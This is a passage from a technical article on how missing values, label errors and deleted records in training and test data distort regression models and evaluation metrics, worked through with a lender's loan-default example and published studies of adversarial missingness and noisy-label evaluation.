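| Dataset | Attack on mean imputation | Attack on row dropping | Attack on regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Wine quality | 5.5% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
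| Diabetes | not applicable | 12.5% | not applicable |
| California housing | 18.1% | 40.2% | 41.1% |

Most of these shares are below 20%, but two of the three attacks on the housing dataset required about 40%. Median income was by far the most important attribute in that dataset, so it was presumably harder to hide. Few lenders would overlook a column missing 40% of its values. Mean imputation was the easiest treatment to exploit in all three datasets where the researchers could test it.

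When the attacker correctly guessed how the lender would treat blanks, the attribute lost its statistical significance every time. Blanking the same number of values at random never had this effect, but it could still change the model. In the housing data, random blanking followed by mean imputation reduced the weight of income from 0.45 to 0.35, because the model relied partly on correlated columns instead.

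The targeted attack also did as much harm as deleting the column. With 18% of incomes blanked and mean imputation, the housing model's error was 0.59, the same as without the income column, compared with 0.42 after random blanking. In the wine data, accuracy hardly changed under the attack or without the alcohol column. As with column removal, the attack's effect on the scores therefore depends on how well other columns can replace the attribute.

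Some attacks failed when the attacker guessed wrong about how the lender handled missing values. Rules designed for mean imputation rarely worked against other treatments, except on the German credit data, while rules designed for row dropping usually worked. MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which repeatedly estimates missing values from the other columns, resisted the attacks best. It kept the attribute significant in the wine and housing data, but not in the German credit data, nor in the diabetes data when the attack was designed for row dropping. Even where the attribute stayed significant, the model's weights ended up closer to the attacker's target than after random blanking. The researchers used only one set of MICE estimates each time, and they note that combining several, as MICE is designed to do, could weaken the attacks.

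These experiments covered only linear and logistic regression, and the attacker knew a lot, including every value in the training file and the type of model. The peer-reviewed version, *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2026), reports a case in which the attack moved the estimated effect of a treatment from −1.61% to as much as 10%, so an analyst would have got both the sign and the size wrong. The result held for regression models with different structures, even when the attacker could modify only part of the training data.

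Collecting more records does not help if the attacker can blank the same share of them. With 10,000 applicants instead of 100, blanking 1,500 low-income defaulters would still produce default rates of 14% and 10%. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who can inspect the data and delete up to a fixed share of the values in each column. It contrasts this setting with clean data, where the error of linear regression goes to zero as the dataset grows.

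### Searching for the most harmful pattern

Koyuncu and colleagues design each attack for a known type of model and a known way of handling missing values. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, present SAVAGE, a tool that needs no such knowledge because it runs the whole process of cleaning and training and measures the resulting score. They intend it for people who want to test their own systems. It covers missing values, wrong labels, and selection bias, which in their experiments means dropping records that match a pattern.

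A pattern consists of conditions and a probability. For example, it might blank the incomes of 95% of self-employed borrowers who defaulted. SAVAGE searches for harmful patterns at two levels. The upper level selects the attributes for the conditions. It starts with single attributes, keeps the most damaging ones, adds another attribute to each and repeats until the damage stops growing. For each combination, the lower level adjusts the ranges in the conditions and the probability based on the results of earlier trials. Throughout the search, a budget limits the share of affected rows.

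The experiments use datasets on census incomes (Adult), staff resignations (Employee), credit card defaults, police searches and diabetes diagnoses, among others. The cleaning tools range from simple imputation to automatic systems such as BoostClean and DiffPrep, which adapt the cleaning to the model.

With logistic regression, missing values in fewer than 10% of the rows of one column lowered AUC by more than 0.05 for most cleaning methods. At 30%, AUC fell by more than 0.15 in most cases. On the credit card data, the closest match to the lender's table, AUC fell less than this with DiffPrep and with an imputation method that copies values from similar records. The loss was also smaller on the police data, where no attribute predicts the outcome very well, so an attacker has less predictive information to remove.

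The next table shows AUC on Adult after BoostClean handled the missing values. For random corruption, the table gives the worst result from 100 attempts. Gradient Cancelling is an existing poisoning attack that alters attribute values.

| Corruption | 10% of rows | 30% of rows | 50% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

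An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not. The same reversal occurred in the loan example with 17 blanks, where low-income applicants began to look safer than high-income ones.

Filling blanks with the median did worse than filling them with the mean in every test, although statisticians often prefer the median because extreme values affect it less. Yes-or-no attributes explain the difference. Suppose 520 of 1,000 borrowers have a savings account and an attacker blanks this entry for 50 of those 520. That leaves 470 "yes" entries and 480 "no" entries, so the median is "no" and the lender fills in all 50 blanks wrongly. The mean would fill them with a value about halfway between "yes" and "no".

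For the same budget, selection bias and wrong labels did more damage than missing values. In the Employee data, a budget of 25% pushed AUC below 0.45 with every cleaning tool, about as bad as missing values in 50% of rows. In the Adult data, 15% was enough to push AUC below 0.6. When a record is missing one value, the other columns may make up for it, but a wrong label or a missing record changes how often a type of person appears with each outcome.

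Zhu and colleagues also tested methods that train fairer models on Adult, with a budget of 10%. Before any corruption, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 of 0.56 and every fairness method reached at least 0.47. The corruption reduced F1 as follows.

| Method | F1 after label errors | F1 after selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.33 |
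| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Method designed for this type of error | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The search in this test was set up to make the models unfair, so the fall in F1 was a side effect. The methods in the last row reduced unfairness compared with ordinary logistic regression, but they still made far more mistakes than before the corruption. A lender that checked only for equal treatment of groups could approve a model that rarely identifies a default correctly.

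The effect of the cleaning tool also depended on the model. With 30% missing values in Adult, the AUC gap between the best and worst cleaning tools was 0.3 for neural networks and 0.2 for decision trees, but only 0.1 for random forests. A lender that uses a random forest therefore depends less on picking the right tool.

One comparison uses 905 records of people in India, some of whom have type 2 diabetes. Shades-of-Null, an earlier benchmark, uses hand-written patterns of missing values, based on which attributes are important or correlated. SAVAGE found a pattern in which values are missing for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. On clean data, F1 was 0.95. With 10% of rows affected, it was 0.88 under the hand-written patterns and 0.81 under SAVAGE's. With 30% affected, it was 0.87 under the hand-written patterns and 0.36 under SAVAGE's.

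The gap arises mainly because SAVAGE's pattern depends on the label, diagnosis, while the hand-written patterns did not. As a result, only people with diabetes have blanks in the training data, but in this experiment the test data had blanks scattered at random. The model may have learned to treat the filled-in value as a sign of diabetes, which would fail when healthy people had blanks too.

By default, SAVAGE considers only patterns that include the true label. Zhu and colleagues checked this rule by testing all 5,619 possible patterns for missing values in one column of the Employee data. The rule, together with a requirement that blanks depend on the hidden value, removed more than two-thirds of the patterns but none of the 16 most harmful ones. Patterns that include the label are realistic for an attacker who edits a finished file, because the file already contains the labels. They are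 less realistic for many accidents. For example, an applicant who leaves the income field empty does not yet know whether they will default. However, staff who complete files only after a borrower misses a payment could produce such a pattern by mistake.

SAVAGE also scores its candidates on the same test data used to report the damage. Picking the lowest of many scores makes the result look somewhat worse than it would on new data, especially with only 905 records. This could explain a difference of a few hundredths, but hardly a fall from 0.95 to 0.36. On the largest dataset, 3.2 million loan applications, the researchers searched a 1% sample, which took less than 20 minutes, and then tried the patterns they found on the full data. Some still lowered AUC by more than 0.15.

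To harm one group, Jagielski and colleagues concentrated wrong labels in that group. When SAVAGE could place the same number of label errors anywhere, it was tested on 20 randomly chosen target groups, and in over 90% of them it reduced the group's AUC by more than twice as much. The most harmful errors were often in other groups. A lender that finds poor results for seasonal workers and checks only their records could therefore miss the cause, which might be in the records of contract workers with similar incomes.

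## What evaluation metrics show when the data is corrupted

So far, the lender has mostly tested its models on correct data. When the test data is also corrupted, a good model can score poorly, or a damaged model can score well.

### Random flips in the test set

Suppose that every test label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whether or not the model's prediction is right. A correct prediction still looks correct if its label did not flip, and a wrong prediction looks correct if its label did. For a model with true accuracy *a*,

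measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

The effect on the other metrics is easier to follow in a larger example, a test set of 10,000 loans with 1,000 defaults. A strong model flags 900 of the defaults and 180 of the repaid loans. The next table shows its scores with correct labels and its average scores after 5% of the labels are flipped at random.

| | Correct labels | 5% of labels flipped |
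|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 864 |
| False negatives | 100 | 536 |
| False positives | 180 | 216 |
| True negatives | 8,820 | 8,384 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 61.7% |
| F1 | 86.5% | 69.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.0% | 79.6% |

The model and its predictions are the same in both columns, so the same 1,080 loans are flagged. Precision follows the same formula as accuracy because 5% of those loans' labels flip. Recall falls by 28 points because its denominator, the number of recorded defaults, now includes many repaid loans.

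If 5% of the lender's test labels are wrong, even a perfect model would score only 95%. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that under class-conditional noise, the highest expected accuracy is 1 minus the flip rate, as long as each class is more likely to get its correct label than any wrong one. If the lender's model scores 98% on a large test set with this error rate, the label errors cannot be independent of its predictions.

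### Why recall suffers most when defaults are rare

There are nine times as many repaid loans as defaults, so the 5% flip rate mislabels 450 repaid loans as "default" and 50 defaults as "repaid". Of the 1,400 recorded defaults, 950 (68%) are real. The model flags 90% of the real defaults and 2% of the others, so its measured recall is 0.68 × 90% + 0.32 × 2%, or about 62%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other default rates, with the same flip rate. In every row, the model has a true recall of 90% and a true specificity of 98%. Specificity is the share of repaid loans that the model correctly passes.

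| Default rate | Recorded defaults that are real | Measured recall | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 89% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 68% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 28% | 26.6% | 97.9% |

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect diagnosis. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that as a disease becomes more common, the error in measured recall shrinks and the error in measured specificity grows. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives the example of a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity, judged against labels that are 90% accurate. If the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, its measured recall is 50% when 10% of cases are positive and 68% when 30% are.

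If the default rate falls, a lender could therefore see lower recall than last year, even though the model and the flip rate have not changed.

### Flips in one direction

One-sided noise affects different metrics depending on its direction. The next table compares two kinds of error, each with a flip rate of 2% and random within the class it affects.

| Metric | Correct labels | 200 defaults recorded as repaid | 200 repaid loans recorded as defaults |
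|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| F1 | 86.5% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.0% | 93.0% | 86.7% |

When some defaults are recorded as repaid, the remaining defaults are a fair sample of all defaults, so measured recall does not change. Precision falls because some of the defaults that the model correctly flagged now count as false positives. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that measured precision equals true precision multiplied by 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is the share of defaults recorded as repaid. Here *γ* is 20%, so measured precision is 0.8 × 83.3% = 66.7%.

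The same rule can create an apparent difference between groups. Suppose the model has a precision of 83.3% for both salaried and self-employed borrowers, but the file mislabels 10% of salaried borrowers' defaults and 30% of self-employed borrowers' defaults as non-defaults. Measured precision is then 75% for salaried borrowers and 58% for self-employed borrowers. An analyst could conclude that the model wrongly flags too many self-employed borrowers, when the gap comes from less accurate labels for that group.

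### A linear rule for balanced accuracy and AUC

Balanced accuracy and AUC follow a simpler rule than recall or F1. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe corrupted labels with two contamination rates:

- *α* is the share of recorded defaults that are really repaid loans.
- *β* is the share of loans recorded as repaid that are really defaults.

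These differ from flip rates, which start from the true class. In the example with 5% random flips, *α* is 450 / 1,400 = 32.1%, and *β* is 50 / 8,600 = 0.6%. If the errors within each true class are random, then

measured AUC = (1 − *α* − *β*) × true AUC + (*α* + *β*) / 2

Since AUC compares pairs of loans, suppose the lender picks one recorded default and one loan recorded as repaid. There are three possibilities:

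- Both labels are right in 67.5% of pairs, so the model ranks them correctly as often as its true AUC implies.
- Both labels are wrong in 0.2% of pairs, which reverses the result.
- One label is wrong in the other 32.4%, so the two loans have the same true outcome and each is equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up gives the formula. A model with a true AUC of 0.98 would measure about 0.82, and a perfect one about 0.84.

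The same formula holds for balanced accuracy. The true balanced accuracy in the first table is 0.94, so the measured value should be 0.673 × 0.94 + 0.164, or about 0.80, which matches the 79.6% from the counts. Menon and colleagues also show that no other weighting of the two error rates follows such a linear rule for every possible *α* and *β*. Because *α* and *β* do not depend on the model, random label errors within each class do not change how models rank on these two metrics, apart from sampling error.

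The formula also explains the difference between the two kinds of one-sided error. The 200 false defaults make up 17% of the 1,200 recorded defaults, while the 200 hidden defaults make up 2% of the 9,200 loans recorded as repaid. Balanced accuracy gives both recorded classes equal weight, so the same number of errors distorts the score more when they fall in the smaller class.

### When label errors are not independent of the model's errors

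All these formulas fail if the model is more likely, or less likely, to make mistakes on examples with wrong labels. In the loan example, the model makes 280 mistakes and the file has 500 wrong labels. If every mistake fell on a wrong label, the model's predictions would match those 280 labels and differ from only the other 220 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 97.8%. If no mistake fell on a wrong label, measured accuracy would be 92.2%. The formula for independent errors gives 92.5%, close to the bottom of this range.

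The lender has to work backward from the measured accuracy to the true one. If it measures 92.5% and knows only that 5% of the labels are wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 87.5% to 97.5%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds for this case.

The labels can also contain more errors than the model's predictions. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users or outside reviewers have higher error rates than the best spam filters. Suppose users mislabel 5% of messages at random and a filter misclassifies 0.5% of them. Its measured error rate is 5.45%. Halving the filter's errors would only lower that rate to 5.23%, because almost all of the measured error comes from the users. Cormack and Kołcz consider such labels suitable for training filters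 but a problem when researchers treat them as the truth.

### How to correct a score

If the lender knows the error rates of its labels, it can estimate the true counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which is about language models that grade answers. It uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For any set of *n* loans,

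true defaults = (recorded defaults − *f* × *n*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of real defaults that the file records as defaults, and *f* is the share of repaid loans that it records as defaults. With 5% random flips, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. The lender applies the formula separately to the loans that the model flagged and those it passed:

- Flagged loans: (864 − 0.05 × 1,080) / 0.90 = 900 defaults
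- Passed loans: (536 − 0.05 × 8,920) / 0.90 = 100 defaults

These are the true positives and false negatives from the table with correct labels, so the lender can recalculate every metric except AUC from them. It can correct AUC by reversing Menon and colleagues' linear rule. When the flips are random, the correction for accuracy simplifies to (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed flip rate. The next table shows what the lender would calculate if it assumed a different rate when the true rate was 5%.

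| Assumed flip rate | Corrected accuracy | Corrected precision | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96.2% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| 5% | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 6% | 98.3% | 84.1% | 99.9% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed flip rate hardly affects precision but changes recall by 8 to 10 points. The model passed 8,920 loans, so each extra point in the assumed rate reclassifies about 89 recorded defaults as label errors, and the model missed only 100 real defaults. If the lender assumed a rate of 6.1%, it would calculate a negative number of missed defaults. To estimate a flip rate near 5% to within one point, the lender would have to check about 1,825 randomly chosen loans.

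*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction magnifies errors in the assumed rates in proportion to 1/*J*, where *J* is the denominator *s* − *f*. With 5% random flips, *J* is 0.9, so this effect is small. With 40% random flips, *J* is 0.2, and the correction multiplies such errors by five.

Fiedler also warns against measuring the rates once and reusing them. He tested language models that graded other models' answers to exam questions. One grader had a *J* of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. For the same reason, the lender should not use label error rates from salaried borrowers to correct a score for the self-employed.

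If the lender has only a plausible range for the rates, it can repeat the correction with many values from that range, as *Rapid point-of-care quantification of high-sensitivity C-reactive protein in pulpal blood* did for a test of inflamed tooth pulp. The researchers assumed that the dentists' diagnoses had a recall of 75–90% and a specificity of 60–80%. Across 10,000 simulations, the median corrected recall of the test was 56%, and the middle half of the results ran from 42% to 69%.

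### When a small checked sample is better

The lender could also ignore the doubtful labels and test the model only on loans that reviewers have checked. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a corrected accuracy, which shows which method is more precise:

variance = [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*k*₀ + *a*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*k*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

*m* is the measured accuracy on *n* loans, and *a* is the corrected accuracy. The checked sample contains *k*₁ correct predictions and *k*₀ wrong ones. *q*₁ is the share of the correct predictions that match the recorded labels, and *q*₀ is the share of the wrong ones that don't. Both shares are 0.95 in the example with 5% random flips.

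If reviewers check 1,000 more loans, they can use them to correct the score from the 10,000 doubtful labels or test the model on them directly. For the model with 97.2% accuracy, the corrected score has a margin of error of ±1.6 points and the direct test has one of ±1.0, so the corrected score is less precise than the direct test. For a model with 70% accuracy, the margin is ±1.8 points with the correction and ±2.8 with the direct test. The correction helps most when the labels are good and the model is often wrong.

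Wrong labels make the accuracy estimate less precise even if the lender knows the flip rate exactly. Lam and Stork calculate how many noisy test records are needed to match one perfectly labelled record, and find that the number can be surprisingly low. In the loan example, it is about 3.2 for the model with 97.2% accuracy and about 1.6 for the earlier candidate model with 89.5%.

### Missing records and values in the test set

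Suppose 88% of the lender's borrowers live in cities and 12% in rural areas, and the model's predictions are correct for 95% of urban borrowers and 75% of rural ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 75% = 92.6%. Deleting all rural borrowers from the test set raises measured accuracy to 95%, and deleting half of them raises it to 93.7%. With half deleted, measured accuracy for rural borrowers still averages 75%, but its margin of error grows from ±5.5 to ±7.7 points if the test set originally had 2,000 borrowers, because the number of rural borrowers falls from 240 to 120.

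Unlike with label errors, no formula can recover the score for a deleted group. The lender would need to know how large the group was and how well the model works for it, and the remaining records contain neither.

Removing a group can also lower a score when the model performs equally well for every group. Suppose the strong model from the first table has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98% for both groups, but 30% of rural borrowers default, compared with 7.3% of urban ones. Without the rural borrowers, recall and balanced accuracy stay the same, but precision falls from 83.3% to 77.9% because defaults are rarer among the loans that remain.

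AUC can change even more. The earlier model that used only the number of missed payments had an AUC of 0.72. If someone deletes the borrowers with three or more missed payments from the test set, everyone left has the same score, so the AUC falls to 0.50.

*Selective blanking* can make a poor model look good if the same pattern appears in the training and test sets. In the earlier example, an attacker blanks the incomes of 15 of the 25 defaulters among 100 applicants, and a model with a column marking missing incomes learns to flag every applicant whose income is blank. On test data with the same pattern, it has a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% and an accuracy of 90%. If new applicants all state their incomes, the model flags none of them, so its recall falls to 0% and its accuracy to 75%. Dropping incomplete rows does not fix the test, because only 10 of the remaining 85 applicants defaulted,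 and a model that flags nobody would have a measured accuracy of 88%.

*Column removal* is different because a correct test set without the column still gives an accurate score for a model that does not use it. But the lender can't see how much better a model with the column would have been. If the column is missing only from the test set, a model that uses it either fails to run or uses a filled-in value, which lowers the score for a reason that may not apply to new loans. High accuracy also does not rule out an attack on a column, as the wine data showed.

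### Measuring fairness without the group column

If someone deletes the column that records where borrowers live, the lender can still calculate overall accuracy from the same predictions, and the result is still 92.6%. But the lender can no longer calculate accuracy for each group, so it loses the evidence of a 20-point gap in accuracy between groups. The gap remains even if the model never used the column.

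The lender might estimate each borrower's group from a proxy, such as their phone number's area code. Suppose the proxy is right for 90% of urban borrowers and 90% of rural ones, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. The result for 10,000 borrowers is as follows.

| Estimated group | Really urban | Really rural | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7,920 | 120 | 94.7% |
| Rural | 880 | 1,080 | 84.0% |

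The measured gap is 10.7 points, about half the true one. Nearly half of the borrowers the proxy places in the rural group live in cities, because the urban group is much larger. The same effect reduced recall when defaults were rare. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − *α* − *β*, where *α* and *β* are now the shares of each estimated group that belong to the other.

A proxy can also exaggerate the gap. The 880 misplaced urban borrowers might live on the edges of cities, where the model could be right only 75% of the time. If urban accuracy is still 95% overall, the estimated groups would have accuracies of 75.0% and 96.9%, a gap of nearly 22 points. The lender can't tell from the proxy alone which situation it is in. It would have to ask a random sample of borrowers from each estimated group where they live, then compare the model's accuracy for borrowers the proxy placed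 correctly with its accuracy for those the proxy misplaced.

### Corruption in training, evaluation or both

When only the training set is corrupted, metrics computed on correct test data measure the damage directly. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, trained the same type of image network with and without label noise on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was 95.36% after training on clean labels and 58.35% after training with 50% label noise.

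A single metric can still mislead. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, flipped the training labels of network connections close to a model's decision boundary. A support vector machine then had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 73%, but its accuracy and precision were only 57%. These figures match a model that labels every connection as an attack, since 57% of the test connections were attacks. Such a model would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. If 10% of borrowers default, flagging every borrower would give an F1 of only 18%, so the lender needs to know the share of defaults before it can judge an F1 score.

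Butt and colleagues also flipped 20% of the training labels at random. Reported accuracy rose for three of the four models, although they describe a fall in every metric. Logistic regression, for example, rose from 85.8% to 87.0%. The test labels were probably correct, because randomly flipping 20% of them would have lowered a score of 85.8% to about 71%.

Training accuracy is a poor substitute for a correct test set. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which 25% of the labels are randomly flipped. With few records, a model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and reach a training accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 75%. With more records, the best model has a training accuracy of 75% but a true accuracy of 100%.

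Random flips in every set lower the measured scores. Flips that follow a pattern can raise them, because the model learns the pattern and its predictions then match the flipped test labels. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 defaults in the test set of 10,000 loans are by self-employed borrowers. The strong model flags 270 of these 300, along with 54 self-employed borrowers who repaid. An attacker records all defaults by self-employed borrowers as "repaid", and a model trained on those labels flags no self-employed borrowers.

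The final table shows the scores that the lender would see. The corruption does not affect the model in the "Evaluation sets only" column, so its true scores are those in the "No corruption" column. The "All sets" model is the same as the "Training set only" model, which is tested on correct labels. The "All sets" model therefore has a true recall of 63%, although the lender measures 90%. With all sets corrupted, measured accuracy is higher than with no corruption, and no other metric is lower.

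The balanced accuracy row also gives the AUC of the model's yes-or-no flags, because balanced accuracy and AUC are equal when a model gives only two different scores. The last row is for the separate case in which someone removes all rural borrowers. It is based on the assumption that a model trained without them classifies 65% of them correctly instead of 75%.

| Metric | No corruption | Training set only | Evaluation sets only | All sets |
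|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 63.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| F1 | 86.5% | 71.8% | 70.8% | 86.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, or AUC of the flags | 94.0% | 80.8% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when rural borrowers are removed instead | 92.6% | 91.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

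## Choosing a model when validation labels may be wrong

To choose between two models, the lender only needs to know which is more accurate, not exactly how accurate each one is. If wrong labels lowered both models' scores by the same amount, the better model would still score higher. Whether they do depends on how the label errors relate to the models' mistakes.

### When the best model still scores highest

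Chen and colleagues argue that developers can rely on a noisy validation set under three assumptions:

- The noise is class-conditional.
- Each true class receives its correct label more often than any single wrong one.
- A perfect classifier is among the candidates.

They prove that the perfect classifier then has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels. A model that scores close to this maximum must also be close to perfect:

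true error ≤ (highest possible measured accuracy − measured accuracy) / *g*

Here *g* is the smallest difference between the chance of a correct label and the chance of any one wrong label. With 5% random flips, the highest possible measured accuracy is 95% and *g* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A loan model with a measured accuracy of 93% therefore has a true error of at most 2.2%.

These are expected values, and a real validation set adds sampling error. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, a model's score on *n* records exceeds its expected score by no more than √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)). For 1,000 records and 99% confidence, this limit is 4.8 percentage points. It applies to a single model fixed in advance, and the score measures agreement with the noisy labels, not the true ones. To cover 20 candidates at once, the limit rises to 6.2 points.

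The third assumption is unrealistic for loans. Some borrowers default because they later lose their jobs, which no column in the table can predict, so no candidate is perfect. The theorem does not determine which of two imperfect models will score higher.

### Random flips narrow the lead

If every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, the lender can do without a perfect candidate. The formula for measured accuracy in the previous section implies that

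expected measured lead = (1 − 2*e*) × true lead

The better model therefore stays ahead on average as long as *e* is below 50%, but by a smaller margin. Suppose two models disagree on 6% of loans, and the better one is right about two-thirds of those. Its true lead is 2 points, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces the expected lead to 1.2 points. On a validation set of 2,000 loans, the flips raise the chance that the worse model scores higher from less than 0.1% to about 1%. If the true lead were half a point, that chance would rise from about 17% to 28%.

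Validation needs the same increase in records as training does. At a flip rate of 20%, the lender would need about 5,600 loans to be as confident as it would be with 2,000 correctly labeled ones.

### Hidden defaults favour models that miss defaults

Label errors that all go in one direction can rank the wrong model first, no matter how large the validation set is. Suppose the set has 10,000 loans, of which 1,000 defaulted, and 400 of the defaults, chosen at random, are mislabeled "repaid". The table compares two candidate models and a model that never flags a loan.

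| | Model C | Model D | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of repaid loans wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| True accuracy | 94.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| True balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 74.5% | 50.0% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 90.7% | 73.5% | 50.0% |

Model C flags 360 of the 400 hidden defaults, and each of these correct predictions counts as a mistake. It misses the other 40, and those misses count as correct. The net loss is 320 predictions, or 3.2 points. Model D flags exactly half of the hidden defaults, so its gains and losses cancel out. The useless model gains 4 points and overtakes model C.

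This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem. A default still has a 60% chance of being labeled correctly. A perfect model would score 96%, higher than any model in the table, but the lender has no such model to choose.

The same errors distort the choice of threshold. To maximize accuracy, a lender should flag a loan when its risk of default is above 50%. If only 60% of defaults are labeled as defaults, a loan with a true risk *p* appears to have a risk of 0.6*p*, which exceeds 50% only when *p* is above 83%. A lender that tunes the threshold on these labels would approve loans with a true risk between 50% and 83%.

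Balanced accuracy ranks the models correctly because it follows the linear rule that Menon and colleagues proved for label errors that are random within each class. But it may not match the lender's costs. With a default rate of 10%, it gives one missed default the same weight as nine wrongly flagged loans. If the lender's costs have a different ratio, the lender should first estimate the true counts with the correction described earlier, then calculate the cost of each model's mistakes.

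### When candidates have learned the errors

Balanced accuracy can also fail if the training and validation sets share a pattern of errors. Suppose a validation set of 10,000 loans has the label "repaid" on all 400 defaults by one kind of borrower, and the training set has the same error. Model E learns this pattern and model F does not. Apart from those 400 loans, each model makes 500 mistakes, including 100 missed defaults.

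| | Model E, which learned the flips | Model F, which did not |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 91% | 95% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| True balanced accuracy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Model E's predictions match all 400 wrong labels, while model F's correct predictions count as 400 extra mistakes. Collecting more records from the same source would only make the lender more certain of the wrong choice.

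Missing records can also reverse a ranking, even when every remaining label is correct. The earlier model, here called model G, was right for 95% of urban borrowers and 75% of rural ones. If a model H is right for 94% and 88%, it is more accurate overall, by 93.3% to 92.6%, but model G scores higher, by 95% to 94%, when the validation data leaves out the rural borrowers.

### How often rankings change in practice

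*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines accidental label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. The researchers estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw.

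In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the 50,000 validation images. Experts later reviewed some images the software had not flagged and found many more problems, which suggests the true share is closer to 20%.

Even so, correcting the labels the workers had identified as wrong left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. Images with corrected labels made up only 2.9% of those used in the comparison, so most of the differences between models came from other images.

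On the corrected images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Like model E, the larger models had matched the wrong labels more often.

Northcutt and colleagues simulated a higher proportion of mislabelled images by removing correctly labelled ones from the test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy when mislabelled images reached 9% of the set. The simulation did not retrain the models, so it does not show how they would compare if their training data also contained more label errors.

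The choice of images may also have helped the ResNet models. A ResNet-50 supplied the predictions used to flag the ImageNet errors and suggest new labels, so the corrected images are those where workers agreed with its suggestion. But a similar reversal occurred among 13 models for CIFAR-10, where the smaller VGG-11 beat VGG-19 on the corrected labels, although both belong to the same family as the model that flagged the errors.

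Bernhardt and colleagues produced a reversal in a whole evaluation set. They mislabeled 40% of the photographs, which belonged to ten classes, in both the training and evaluation sets. The errors were either symmetric or instance-dependent. One model used co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct examples for each other. The other used self-supervised learning, which starts by learning from images without labels.

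The "expected" column in the next table shows the score each model would get if the label errors were unrelated to its predictions. Then 60% of its correct predictions and, by chance, about 4.4% of its wrong ones would be counted as correct.

| Label errors | Model | True accuracy | Expected | Measured | After relabelling 20% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 62.5% |
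| Symmetric | Self-supervised | 80.2% | 49.0% | 48.9% | 67.4% |
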